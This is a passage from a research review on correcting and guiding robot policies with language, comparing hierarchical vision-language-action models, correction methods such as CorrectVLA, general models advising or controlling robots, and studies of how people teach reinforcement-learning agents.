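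| Preparing and cleaning the plate | 80%, 55% | 85%, 60% | 15 to 25 | 15 to 25 |

Retraining kept most of the benefit of live correction in two of the three tasks, and a person no longer had to be present. The corrections contained only 4% to 11% as many segments as the original recordings. Before retraining, the high-level policy rarely corrected anything, although its training data contained plenty of corrections. Afterwards it output instructions to wiggle an object that had caught on the bag, or to wipe parts of the plate that the robot had missed. Each policy had 20 trials, so one trial changes a result by five percentage points, and small differences between stages mean little.

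The flat policy, which has no hierarchy, was trained on the same demonstrations as the base policy, and nobody had corrected either one before they were compared. The comparison shows that a hierarchy helped, mostly in the later stages and in packing the first item. It doesn't compare verbal corrections with takeovers, because nobody took over the controls of the flat policy to improve it.

Reacting to mistakes seems to matter more than knowing the right order of steps. Shi and colleagues replaced the high-level policy with a fixed list of commands, the best sequence they had seen in earlier attempts. The robot did up to 30 percentage points worse than with the base policy, because it kept following the list even when something had gone wrong.

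### The earlier work behind a spoken correction

The operators who corrected Shi and colleagues' robot had no background in computer science or robotics research, which is encouraging for everyday use. But similar operators also recorded the teleoperated demonstrations, so those giving corrections may have known far better than a new owner what the robot could do.

Those demonstrations took a lot of work. Packing the bag alone required 1,170 recordings with 41,517 labelled segments. Operators saved some labelling time by saying aloud what they were about to do before doing it. They also pressed one pedal for a new skill and another for a correction, so the program could remove the mistake that preceded each correction from the training data.

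Some of this teleoperation was done specifically to make spoken corrections possible. Shi and colleagues watched trained policies and noted where they wished they could tell the robot to adjust its gripper. Operators then recorded those adjustments by teleoperation, with the matching words. Retraining on corrections needed no more teleoperation, but only because people had already demonstrated the movements the corrections would call for. With RT-H, too, verbal corrections took little effort because the robot already had 100,000 demonstrations to connect the words to.

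The motor policy also limits how much a correction can achieve. A person who gives commands throughout a task is close to an ideal high-level policy, yet the robot still failed fairly often in Shi and colleagues' tasks. They conclude that further progress has to come from better movements. RT-H, by contrast, reached very high success rates even on the most precise tasks when a person supplied the phrases, so most of its failures when working alone came from choosing the wrong phrase.

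### Robots that obey without learning

More recent systems use language between the levels without learning from the person who corrects them. The robot in *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) responds to spoken requests and objections, and Chen and colleagues trained their steerable policies to follow commands at several levels. Both systems obey corrections but do not use them for later training. Two other systems learn which words to use from practice rather than from a human teacher. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy, 2026) searches for commands that help a frozen VLA, and *Select-to-Act* (Zhang, Koziak and Guo, 2026) trains an agent to choose among written tips.

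| System | Who or what gives the commands | What later training uses |
|---|---|---|
| RT-H | The policy, or a person who steps in | The person's phrases |
| Yell At Your Robot | The high-level policy, or a person who steps in | The person's spoken commands |
| Hi Robot | A vision-language model that takes the person's remarks into account | Nothing from the person's remarks |
| Steerable policies | A person or a vision-language model | Nothing from the person's commands |
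| Learned language steering | A trained high-level policy | The robot's own successes and failures |
| Select-to-Act | A trained high-level policy that picks from a document | The reward |

Hi Robot clears tables, makes sandwiches and collects groceries. Its high-level model picks a new command every second, or immediately if the person speaks. When a person says "that's not trash" as the robot is picking up a bowl, the model issues a command that makes the robot put the bowl back. The person can then signal the robot to resume its task.

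The robot learned to respond to such remarks mostly from invented ones. People divided teleoperated demonstrations into skills lasting one to three seconds, and a vision-language model made up requests that could have led to each skill, such as asking for lettuce just before the robot picks it up. Without these invented examples, the robot ignored objections and added ingredients that the person had ruled out. An evaluator who did not know which system was running rated how well each system's commands matched the person's wishes. Hi Robot scored over 40% higher on average than the same robot with GPT-4o choosing the commands.

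When an expert typed the commands instead, Hi Robot's motor policy was nearly flawless. Chen and colleagues found much the same with their steerable policies. A person could interrupt the robot, type any kind of command and click on the image to mark a place, but had to wait at least two seconds between commands so that they couldn't simply teleoperate the robot in words. The robot completed nearly all its tasks. No kind of command was always best. Short motions, for example, worked best for tasks that depended on spatial relations.

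A vision-language model can also give these commands and adjust them during an attempt. In one attempt, the model gave a command that pointed to a banana, but the robot went to the wrong one, so the model switched to a motion command. It could adjust because its input included the earlier images and commands. This is a form of learning within an attempt, but the models' parameters do not change, and the next attempt starts afresh.

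### When words have little effect

All these motor policies were trained on commands like the ones people later gave them, but most ordinary VLAs were not. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated instructions about *what* to do, such as putting a carrot on a plate, from instructions about *how* to do it, such as grasping the carrot by its green end. They tested five VLAs on short simulated tasks.

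For each failed attempt, a vision-language model watched the recording and wrote a correction. The robot then started again from the same position under one of three conditions. These are the results for the three general-purpose VLAs, over 390 failures:

| Second attempt | Success |
|---|---|
| The original instruction with a new random seed | 28.2% |
| The original instruction and the correction | 12.8% |
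| The original instruction and the opposite of the correction | 11.8% |

The corrections did hardly better than their opposites, so their content had little effect. Trying again without a correction worked best, but that comparison is less fair because the retry changed the random numbers that influence the robot's movements, while the corrected attempts kept the ones that had already led to failure. Live advice was no better, and average success fell from 69.4% to 56.5% when the robot received a new instruction at every check.

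Park and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause. A typical recording has one instruction for the whole episode, so a VLA can learn to use the instruction to recognise the task and rely on the camera for the rest. On some tasks, a robot can do well without learning much about what words mean. *LangForce* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a VLA trained without any instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them.

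To test their explanation, Park and colleagues labeled each segment of the recordings with a description of its movement and retrained the VLAs. The robots then moved in the direction a correction specified about 84% of the time, compared with about 53% without the new descriptions, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. This strongly supports training on words about movements, as RT-H does. But the robots did not become much better at the task. Success after a correction was still only 12.1%, slightly below the 14.4% for trying again.

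The new ability was also limited. When the robots were told to reach around a transparent barrier, every successful attempt went over it instead. When they were told which end of a carrot to grasp, they did no better than chance. Such instructions were rare in the new descriptions, most of which gave a direction. *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) reports that the language in robot training data is much narrower and more repetitive than the language people use, so robots may have the same difficulty with corrections that people give in their own words.

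The experiments used simulated pick-and-place tasks with one type of robot, and a model wrote the corrections. Park and colleagues checked 50 of the corrections and found that 44 matched what had gone wrong. Wrong advice may therefore explain some of the failures, but it probably doesn't explain why good advice and its opposite had such similar results.

### Finding the words that work

If the effect of a command is hard to predict, one solution is to try many and keep those that help. Jeong and colleagues treat this as a reinforcement learning problem in which the actions are sentences and the frozen VLA is part of the agent's surroundings. Their method has three stages:

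1. A vision-language model describes what the robot is doing in recordings of earlier attempts. The high-level policy learns to produce similar commands.
2. A language model writes 16 variations of a whole sequence of commands. The robot tries them, and the high-level policy trains on the best one.
3. A second predictor estimates from the first camera image whether new commands will help. If the estimate is too low, the VLA receives only the original instruction.

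The measure of help is

Δ = success rate with the new commands − success rate with the original instruction

Jeong and colleagues set the cut-off in the third stage using separate cases in which new commands did harm, so that only about 10% of those cases would pass it. With this cut-off, the program still changed the commands in fewer harmful cases, down from 38.9% to 9.3% in simulation and from 61.1% to 2.2% on a physical robot. The 10% limit is guaranteed only if later situations resemble the ones used to set the cut-off.

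Jeong and colleagues also compared learning new commands with retraining the VLA's movements. Learning commands from ten successful recordings per task worked as well as or better than retraining movements on 50. Both methods started from the same VLA, which removes one of the main weaknesses of the RT-H comparison. The result supports the idea that a robot can learn to choose better commands from less data than it needs to learn better movements. It is weaker evidence about human effort, because the recordings were the robot's own successes and contained no takeovers. The number of recordings also probably understates how much the robot practiced, since the search has to try many variations.

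In simulation, commands that changed during the task succeeded 75.0% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a single improved instruction. In one test on the physical robot, a person took a green cube back out of the correct basket. The VLA alone then put it in the wrong one. The high-level policy used the new image to issue an instruction naming the right basket, and the robot recovered. *VLA Grounder* (2026) also looks for better wordings for a frozen VLA instead of retraining it.

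In Select-to-Act, people's advice already exists in writing, and the agent has to learn when each piece applies. In the test, the agent plays a game on a small grid, where it collects items and fights monsters. A document explains how to win, but the details change from game to game, so the agent can't memorise them. Every ten steps, a high-level policy scores each sentence of the document against the current state and picks one. A motor policy then acts with that sentence as an extra input. The high-level policy learns from the predicted reward over those ten steps, plus a small bonus when the states the agent visits match the chosen sentence.

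An earlier method, Reader, processes all the sentences at once. With one monster and simply worded goals, both methods won 99% of games. With more natural wording and the sentences in random order, Zhang, Koziak and Guo's agent won 79% and Reader 63%. Adding a second monster lowered these figures to 29% and 24%, far below the 83% for a planner with a perfect simulator of the game. The agent did much worse without its learned estimate of the reward, so the choice of sentences was not the only reason for the improvement.

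The agent performed about equally well when it kept to one sentence for five to 20 steps, and slightly worse at 40 steps. Choosing a sentence again at every step was clearly worse, and the results varied more from run to run.

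## Which mistakes can guidance at each level repair?

A better command can't help a robot that has the right command but closes its gripper two centimetres too high, and nudging the gripper can't help a robot that is reaching for the wrong bowl. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures of two VLAs by what had gone wrong, then tested how many a person could repair by changing the robot's movements very slightly.

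### Four kinds of failure

The two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, had been trained on the same 40 simulated tabletop tasks. Kwon and colleagues tested them on 90 other tasks with 74 different instructions. For every instruction that a VLA failed at least once, an annotator chose one of four labels.

| Kind of failure | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread task | Told to take the middle bowl of a row on the table, the robot takes the one in the middle of the camera image | 47% | 50% |
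| Wrong object | Asked for the milk, the robot takes a can | 25% | 22% |
| Misjudged movement | The robot reaches the right object but grasps too high or pushes too weakly | 23% | 22% |
| Abandoned plan | The robot completes the first subgoal and never completes the second | 5% | 7% |

These are shares of failing instructions, not of failed attempts. The two columns are very similar, but this may be partly because the VLAs had learned from the same tasks and one person labelled all the failures. A second annotator might have divided the failures differently, especially between the first two kinds. For example, taking the wrong bowl counts as a misread task if the instruction describes the bowl by its position, but as a wrong object if the instruction names it directly.

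Misjudged movements are the only mistakes in which the robot still has the right target and plan. The other kinds account for more than 70% of the failing instructions, and correcting them requires guidance on which object to take or what to do next.

### From a sentence to a nudge

Kwon and colleagues' method, CorrectVLA, repairs misjudged movements without retraining the policy. A person watches a failed attempt once and writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model, GPT-5 mini, turns each clause into a direction of movement, a size and a time window. The program then adds a brief bias to the frozen policy's action:

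corrected a_t = a_t + w · φ(t)

Here w is the size of the nudge, and its sign gives the direction. "Slightly" means 0.3 to 0.5 of the largest step the controller allows, "more" means 0.5 to 0.8, and "much" means 0.8 to 1. The function φ(t) rises from 0 to 1 during the time window and falls back to 0 by its end. If w is −0.6 and the policy is already lowering the gripper by 0.2 of the largest step, the gripper goes down by 0.8 of that step at the peak of the nudge.

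The nudges are short because they only have to bring the robot to a position from which its policy can finish the task. In one simulated task, the robot had to put a bowl in the top drawer but got stuck at the drawer until time ran out after 13.3 seconds. Half a second of extra downward movement at the start prevented this, and the policy did the rest by itself.

The program reuses the same nudge on every later attempt, so it works best when the robot makes the same error at the same moment each time. It repaired nine of ten failures on the drawer task and did worst on a task where the robot failed differently each time. Unlike RT-H and Yell At Your Robot, CorrectVLA doesn't train the policy, so each new task or change in the surroundings needs a new sentence.

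### What the nudges repaired

Kwon and colleagues tested the corrections on π0.5, in simulation and on a physical arm.

| Test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, familiar tasks | 93.1% | 96.3% (65 of 139 failures repaired) |
| Simulation, unfamiliar tasks | 27.1% | 34.4% (33 of 328 failures repaired) |
| Physical arm, same object, two conditions | 10/30 in each | 30/30 in each |
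| Physical arm, new object | 2/30 | 24/30 |
| Physical arm, folding a shirt and stacking boxes | 0/30 in each | 0/30 in each |

In the physical tests, the researchers moved the base of the arm after training, and a policy that had succeeded 95% of the time began to miss its grasps. They wrote one correction for each failing run of ten attempts, which took 40 to 80 seconds. Within a run the arm missed in much the same way each time, so a fixed correction suited the problem well. A constant offset to every movement might also have worked, but they did not test one.

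In the two long tasks, the policy completed at most one step. Nudging the gripper can't supply the next one.

The simulated results are harder to interpret because the researchers applied corrections only after a failure and did not compare them with retrying without correction. When Park and colleagues reran failed attempts by π0, an earlier version of the same VLA, with different random numbers, 36.1% succeeded without any correction. CorrectVLA repaired 47% of the failures on familiar tasks, so chance may explain a good part of that result. The tasks differed, though, and retrying may have worked less often on Kwon and colleagues' tasks.

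The researchers also wrote all the corrections themselves and could revise one that didn't work. Nobody has yet tested whether ordinary users would judge the size and timing of a correction as well as the researchers did. In simulation, the researchers wrote corrections only for tasks the annotator had labelled as misjudged movements. The two long tasks are therefore the only direct test of whether nudges fail on the other kinds of mistake, though it is hard to see how a nudge could convey "the other bowl".

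### When a correction breaks a success

If the robot applies a correction on every attempt, it can also spoil attempts that would have gone well. Kwon and colleagues express the net change in the success rate as

Δ = p · ρ − (1 − p) · β

where p is the share of attempts that fail without the correction, ρ is the share of those failures that the correction repairs, and β is the share of successes that it breaks.

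They measured all three on a task in which the robot puts a mug in a microwave and closes the door. Without the correction, the robot failed 9 of 50 attempts. The correction repaired 5 of the 9 failures but broke 8 of the 41 successes:

Δ = (9/50) · (5/9) − (41/50) · (8/41) = 5/50 − 8/50 = −3/50

The correction lowered the robot's success rate from 82% to 76%. Checking only the attempts that had failed without it would have shown five repairs and missed the successes it turned into failures. If it repaired the same share of failures and spoiled the same share of successes, the correction would help only a robot that failed more than about 26% of its attempts.

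This helps explain why the nudges worked so well on the physical arm. The researchers applied them on every attempt, so the results include any harm they did, but in most of the corrected runs the robot had few successes to lose. On a task that usually goes well, it is safer to wait for a failure and correct only the next attempt, provided the failure hasn't broken anything or put an object out of reach.

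### The right subgoal and the wrong movement

A robot can also have a good subgoal that its motor policy cannot carry out, or that the policy associates with a different movement. The success rate doesn't reveal these problems, because a robot may finish a task while doing something other than its stated subgoal, or fail even though its subgoal was sensible.

*Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) measures the mismatch between subgoals and movements, using recordings of a robot arm pushing coloured blocks around a table. A high-level model turns a task such as "put all the blocks in a vertical line" into subgoals such as "move the green circle near to the green star". A small vision-language-action model then outputs the next eight movements. A third network, trained on human descriptions of the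 recordings, scores how well a subgoal matches a movement.

Wulff and colleagues sampled several pairs of subgoal and movement for the same scene, then trained the high-level model to prefer the subgoal from the best-matching pair over that from the worst. The motor policy didn't change, so this training fits the words of the subgoals to the movements. It could make the subgoals describe the robot's behaviour more accurately, but it can't teach the robot a new movement.

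The training had very little effect on movement. The average error against the recordings fell from 0.164 to 0.163, and human-written subgoals lowered it only to 0.158. In every version, the direction of the generated movements was almost unrelated to that of the recorded ones. The motor policy therefore seems to have been the main weakness, leaving better subgoals little chance to help.

A correct instruction can also come too late. In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user changes the task after a simulated robot has started. The robot completed the new task in only 7% of attempts, because it had learned to begin each task from a normal starting position and was now partway through another. When the robot opened its gripper and ran its past commands in reverse before following the new instruction, success rose to 91% without further training. This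 works only if the robot can undo what it has done, so it would not help after a spill.

### Which level is at fault?

A few tests can narrow down where a failure comes from.

| Test | Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| A person chooses every command | The robot now succeeds | The high-level policy |
| A person chooses every command | The robot still fails | The motor policy |
| The robot receives a correction, then its opposite | Both have the same effect | The motor policy does not use the words |
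| A program compares commanded and actual movements | They differ | The arm or its controller |
| The robot tries again with nothing changed | It often succeeds | Possibly chance |

The first two rows separate RT-H, which mostly chose the wrong phrases, from Shi and colleagues' robot, whose movements held it back.

In the third test, Park and colleagues reasoned that if a policy uses the content of a correction, the correction should repair the most failures, a plain retry fewer, and the reversed correction the fewest. None of the five VLAs showed this order before retraining on descriptions of movements, and only one did afterward. Because a robot can follow advice and still fail, they also checked the direction of its movements.

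Looking inside the network for signs that it has processed the words is less useful. Attention measures how strongly one part of the input influences another, and the VLAs' attention to corrections was between 0.41 and 1.03 times their attention to the original instruction. Even the VLAs with the highest ratios did not clearly do better with a correction than with its opposite.

Some failures involve two levels at once. In one of Zhang, Jin and colleagues' tests, users worded their requests indirectly ("the stove needs to be on now") while a fault shifted every movement by a fixed amount. The robot succeeded 1% of the time on its own, 56% with help with its movements, and 81% when a model also rewrote the request as a plain command. Someone who tried only the first repair might have wrongly concluded that the remaining failures were also movement errors.

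*FIT-MAC* (2026) describes a system that matches the repair to the level of the mistake. A program first diagnoses the failure. If the robot has the wrong target, the system identifies the objects again and returns control to the vision-language-action (VLA) model. If the target is right but the movement is failing, the system keeps the target and hands control to a simple controller that guides the gripper through the grasp or placement.

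### Can a model supply the guidance?

Kwon and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini watch the videos and write the corrections. The model repaired none of the failures, even with up to ten attempts at each. The researchers suggest that people contribute a sense of how large an error was and when it happened, and they doubt that a stronger model alone would close the gap.

RoboThink provides strong evidence that newer models can judge at least some errors of movement. Its motor policy, Fast-WAM, generates movements with the help of a video-prediction model. The researchers added an unknown offset, or *drift*, to every movement command. Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model, checked on the robot every few seconds and estimated the direction and rough size of the drift. These are the success rates on tasks that the researchers had left out of the feedback training:

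| Use of the model's estimate | Constant drift | Random drift | No drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 42% | 96% |
| Added to the policy's instruction as text | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| Subtracted directly from the movements | 84% | 93% | 93% |
| Given as text to a policy trained to read it | 87% | 84% | 89% |

The third row is closest to CorrectVLA, because the policy stays frozen and the program only adjusts its movements. The model's estimates were good enough for those adjustments. The second row fits Park and colleagues' findings, because the untrained policy reacted to the presence of the text but moved the same way when the advice was reversed.

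To teach the policy to use the advice, Zhang, Jin and colleagues paired the same situation with different pieces of advice, each with its own movement, so that the policy couldn't infer the right movement from the scene alone. In a smaller version of the experiment, this step raised success under constant drift from 47% to 82%. The advice also needed to go only to the part of the network that outputs movements. When the part that predicts the scene received it too, the robot did no better than without advice.

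The task was easier than Kwon and colleagues' in one important respect: the model received a table of commanded and actual movements, which showed the drift directly. Even a language model that couldn't see images raised success to 78% under constant drift and 76% under random drift by reading the table. In Kwon and colleagues' physical tests, the arm presumably went where the policy sent it, which was the wrong place, so such a table would probably have shown nothing unusual. It remains open whether a current model could judge that kind of error from video.

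A model's guidance can also cause failures. Without any drift, RoboThink succeeded 7 percentage points less often than the policy alone, partly because the model sometimes reported a drift that wasn't there. Given the gains in the table, RoboThink would still succeed more often overall if constant drift affected more than about one attempt in 12, or random drift more than about one in seven. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) similarly reports that when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra assisted learned policies, the robot sometimes failed tasks that the policy could complete alone, so a helper also has to recognise when to leave the policy in control.

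### General models at the controls

Kwon and colleagues' doubts about stronger models rest on a test in which GPT-6 Astra itself controlled the robot. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it on the 42 simulated tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark. The model chose each position for the grippers, and ordinary software worked out how to move the joints. Its average success rate was higher than that of any of the 40 publicly listed robot policies, but the results varied greatly by type of task.

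| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5, the best listed policy overall |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| New conditions | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

GPT-6 Astra often interpreted the task correctly but lifted an object to the wrong height, approached it at the wrong angle or corrected its movements too late. In a tile game, it could identify the right tile but never completed the task, while the best robot policy succeeded 90% of the time. Over 340 matched attempts, demonstrations lowered its success rate from 22.9% to 17.9% when given as images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% when given in words. The model may have copied positions from demonstrations where the objects were in different places. The researchers stopped their tests on physical robots after the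 model's actions damaged equipment.

These results show that GPT-6 Astra was poor at precise control, but they are weak evidence of how well it can advise another policy. In RoboThink, the same model's advice raised success under constant drift from 9% to 91%. Anthropic found a similar contrast in its own tests in July 2026, where its models mostly failed when driving a robot's joints but completed real tasks when supervising a pretrained controller. In Huh, Gu and colleagues' *HomeBody* (2026), a general model directs a humanoid robot by choosing among ready-made skills for walking, picking up objects and opening drawers. Each skill reports its outcome, so the model can change the plan when one fails.

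Precise control has also improved quickly since September. On 16 tasks with physical two-armed robots, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The newer model could also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave models control of a simulated humanoid. Each model had five practice attempts per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts in new scenes. It was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, which all require accurate movement. Yet across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in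 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The old contrast between understanding a task and moving precisely is therefore becoming too simple, because a model can now move precisely in one task and fail completely in another.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an analysis of robot benchmarks, found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026. Over the next three months, the leading system's odds of outscoring a rival on those tasks rose 21-fold. Direct control is still slow and expensive. On the hardest tasks of one benchmark with physical robots, the best general model finished one in ten, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in computation. RoboThink's simulated tasks were easier, but using a motor policy saved time and money on them. When Claude Opus 5.5 advised the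 policy instead of controlling the robot alone, a successful attempt typically took 55 seconds rather than 2.3 minutes, and the cost per attempt fell from $0.52 to $0.13.

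## At which level do people teach well?

RoboThink's adviser was a model, but many teachers are people, who react late, get bored and sometimes misunderstand the task or the buttons. These weaknesses may matter less at some levels of guidance, but most studies of human teachers vary only its form. Only two of the studies described here compare levels, one about Pac-Man and one about programming a household robot, so the evidence about form is much stronger.

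### Steering with a reward button

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had 18 people train a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie used Q-learning to choose among actions such as picking up the flour or turning towards the oven. Participants gave a reward between −1 and 1 with the mouse, and could click on an object to show what the reward was about. The researchers described these rewards as feedback and told participants they could not tell Sophie what to do.

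Many participants tried to hint at Sophie's next action anyway. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the baking tray while it sat empty on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint to use it next. Eight participants gave fewer than half of their object-specific rewards to the last object Sophie had used. The learning algorithm ignored which object a person had clicked on, so a hint about the next action could reward the previous one. Even so, all but one participant taught Sophie to bake the cake.

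In a companion paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) tested a version with a separate channel for guidance. Before Sophie's next action, a person could right-click on an object, and Sophie then tried to choose an action involving it. A second group of users taught this version, and learning improved significantly on several measures. Clicking on an object narrows the choice of action without moving to a higher level, so this study varied the form of guidance.

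People also gave more praise than criticism. In the first study, 69.8% of rewards were positive, and most participants already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still making many mistakes. They may have wanted to encourage the robot, or may have stopped criticising it because criticism had no visible effect. Adding up people's judgements over time, which TAMER avoids, is riskier when they praise more than they criticise.

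The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training. Participants said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping. This pattern suits Q-learning poorly, because Q-learning benefits more from early rewards. MacGlashan and colleagues instead saw praise fade, although their teachers were responding to behaviour the agent had already learned.

### When advice arrives late

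*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) compared judgements with instructions. Twenty students with no experience of machine learning taught an agent to solve Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must roll back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one. The researchers explained the solution to all of them beforehand. Ten students then pressed a key to agree or disagree with the car's last action, and the other ten told it to go left or right next. Both groups had half a second to respond to each step.

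The students who gave instructions were right nearly twice as often, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. They also responded to nearly twice as large a share of the steps, but the evidence for this difference is much weaker (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues counted it as significant because they used a threshold of 0.1146, exactly the p-value of another of their results, instead of the usual 0.05.

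Reaction time may explain much of the difference in accuracy. The car should keep accelerating in the direction it is already moving, so an instruction to go right is usually still correct one step later. A late "disagree" is more likely to be wrong, because an untrained agent often chooses a different action at the next step. Reaction time would also explain why the mistaken instructions were concentrated in the middle of the valley, where the correct direction changes. The result therefore doesn't show that people judge actions poorly. TAMER and COACH correct for late judgements, and a similar correction might have reduced the gap.

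The same reasoning suggests that higher-level guidance has an advantage. "Go to the elevator" stays correct along a whole corridor, whereas advice to turn the wheels may be out of date within a second. Bignold and colleagues didn't test this, because both groups guided single actions.

Another solution is to let the teacher pause the game. In *Let's Do the Time Warp Again* (Burn, Crabbe and Hwa, 2021), 49 college students taught an agent to play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. A student who saw a mistake could pause, go back up to 50 steps and control the frog from there. Each student had at most ten minutes, and the agent then continued practising alone.

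Agents taught by students averaged a final reward of 40.96, compared with 26.38 for agents without a teacher. Three automatic teachers, which took their advice from an agent that had already learned the game, produced averages between 41.78 and 44.80. A few minutes of help from a student was therefore almost as useful as an automatic teacher that had to be available throughout training.

It is unclear how much of this benefit came from rewinding, because no group gave advice without it. Students still had to play in real time after the rewind. Whenever they pressed no key, the program recorded "do nothing" as their advice and counted it toward their limit of 5,000 actions. Burn and colleagues compared sources of help, and all the guidance was at the level of single movements.

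### Instructions that last

A teacher can also give fewer instructions if each one has a longer effect. In *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019), 24 people aged 18 to 62 each trained two agents to rescue an injured person from a building with a radiation leak. One agent learned from spoken praise and criticism, while the other followed the words "up", "down", "left" and "right".

The second agent kept moving in the advised direction for several steps before choosing its own actions again. It stored the advice and followed it whenever it came back to the same place, until the person gave new advice there. If each instruction lasts five steps, "down, right" can replace ten single-step instructions.

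Participants found this agent less frustrating, more intelligent, easier to understand and quicker to respond. They spent less time training it, and it earned more reward. They gave about the same number of instructions to both agents, so the difference in frustration did not come from having to speak more often. In their explanations, participants mentioned whether they felt powerless, whether they could tell how the agent used their input, how complicated the instructions were and whether the agent acted on them immediately, but not training time or reward.

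The two agents in the study differed in more than the form of guidance. A direction lasted for several steps, while criticism concerned what the agent had just done. The agent that took directions had to recognise only four words, but people could praise or criticise the other in any words they liked. A program trained on film reviews classified each remark as positive or negative, and its mistakes may have contributed to the frustration.

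Krening and Feigh also found that testing a method with a simulated teacher can be misleading. In one test, the teacher gave advice at random on 20% of steps. Longer-lasting advice helped at first but led to worse results later, because the agent kept walking into walls. A person would soon have noticed and told it to turn. Results from the scripted teachers in Le and colleagues' maze and in ILG-Learn could be misleading in the same way.

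People often give instructions without saying exactly when they apply. Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Object-Focused Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, collected advice for a Mario game and attached each piece to a type of object, as in "jump over chasms". The agent tried the advice a set number of times around such objects, then learned from experience where it worked. When advised to jump to the right near an enemy, it learned to do so when the enemy was a moderate distance to the right, but not when it was overhead.

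After 400 trials, the best advice had reduced falls into chasms to about 16%, compared with 34% without advice. An agent given deliberately bad advice also ended at 34%, so it had learned to ignore the advice. Adding warnings about what not to do roughly doubled the reward. However, the researchers collected the advice before training the agents, so the participants could not respond to what an agent did. The experiment tested the value of general advice about movements but did not compare levels.

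### Choosing a robot's next skill

In *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks* (Koert, Kircher and colleagues, 2020), people guided a robot's use of skills instead of its single movements. The twenty participants, most with little or no experience with robots, helped a physical robot finish a cocktail. It could already grasp, pour and move to the shelf, but had not learned the order of these actions. Before each action, a screen showed the robot's choice.

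Everyone taught the robot in two modes, for ten attempts each. In the first, they could reject the proposed skill or suggest another. In the second, they could reject it before the robot acted or rate it afterwards. The robot typically needed 5 attempts with suggestions and 5.5 with ratings to reach 80% of the maximum reward, compared with 111 without help. These figures leave out one person's robot in the first mode and two people's in the second, which never reached 80%.

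The two modes differed more in the time they took, with a median of about 17 minutes for suggestions and 28 for ratings. Many people in the rating mode kept rejecting skills until the robot proposed the one they wanted, and then praised it. They were in effect using ratings as a slow way to give instructions, much as Sophie's teachers had done. They also had to respond both before and after each skill, which probably added to the time.

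Some participants became bored and distracted when they had to wait or could only react to the robot's choices. For future use, 11 of the 20 preferred suggestions, two preferred ratings and six wanted both. Bignold and colleagues describe an earlier study by Cakmak and Thomaz in which a stream of questions from the learner had a similar effect and made some teachers lose track of what they were teaching. These findings about boredom and interruption are only indirect evidence about fatigue over a full day of teaching.

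Ratings also caused confusion between levels. Some participants gave a skill a bad rating because they disliked how the robot had gripped an object. The program learned only which skill to choose, so the rating counted against a choice that may have been correct. Another participant gave bad ratings to correct skills because the robot had first proposed a wrong one, and that participant's robot learned poorly.

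Koert and colleagues varied the form of guidance but not its level, since both modes concerned the choice of skill. Their program could also accept rewards for reaching subgoals. These rewards sped up learning in simulation, but none of the 20 participants used them.

### Right about the order, wrong about the box

In Koert and colleagues' second task, the same people helped the robot sort objects into two boxes. The correct box depended on an object's weight, which the robot could measure but the person could not see. The objects also came in two colours, which were irrelevant to the sorting. People knew the general order of the steps (go to the object, pick it up, take it to a box) but had no reliable way to choose the box.

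Their help still reduced the median number of attempts needed for perfect performance from 16.5 to 12 with suggestions and 11 with ratings, a much smaller benefit than in the cocktail task. The robot also gave its own experience more weight as training continued. If it had learned that a person's suggestion was poor, it could propose an alternative on the screen, usually from around the tenth attempt.

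Only eight of the 20 people accepted all of these alternatives. Six refused more than 60% of them, including one who refused them all. Participants wanted to know the reasons for a proposal, and whether the robot could see colours or feel weight. A person who can always overrule the robot can keep causing mistakes even after it has learned the correct policy, so the interface needs to give people a reason to trust the robot when they are wrong.

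### Do better players make better teachers?

Expertise seems to matter when people describe a strategy. In *Option and constraint generation using Work Domain Analysis*, Tokadli and Feigh (2014) mapped how people familiar with Pac-Man understood the game, from its goals down to their actions. They extended the approach to Mario Bros. in *Application of Abstraction Hierarchies to Incorporate Human Knowledge for Machine Learning* (2015).

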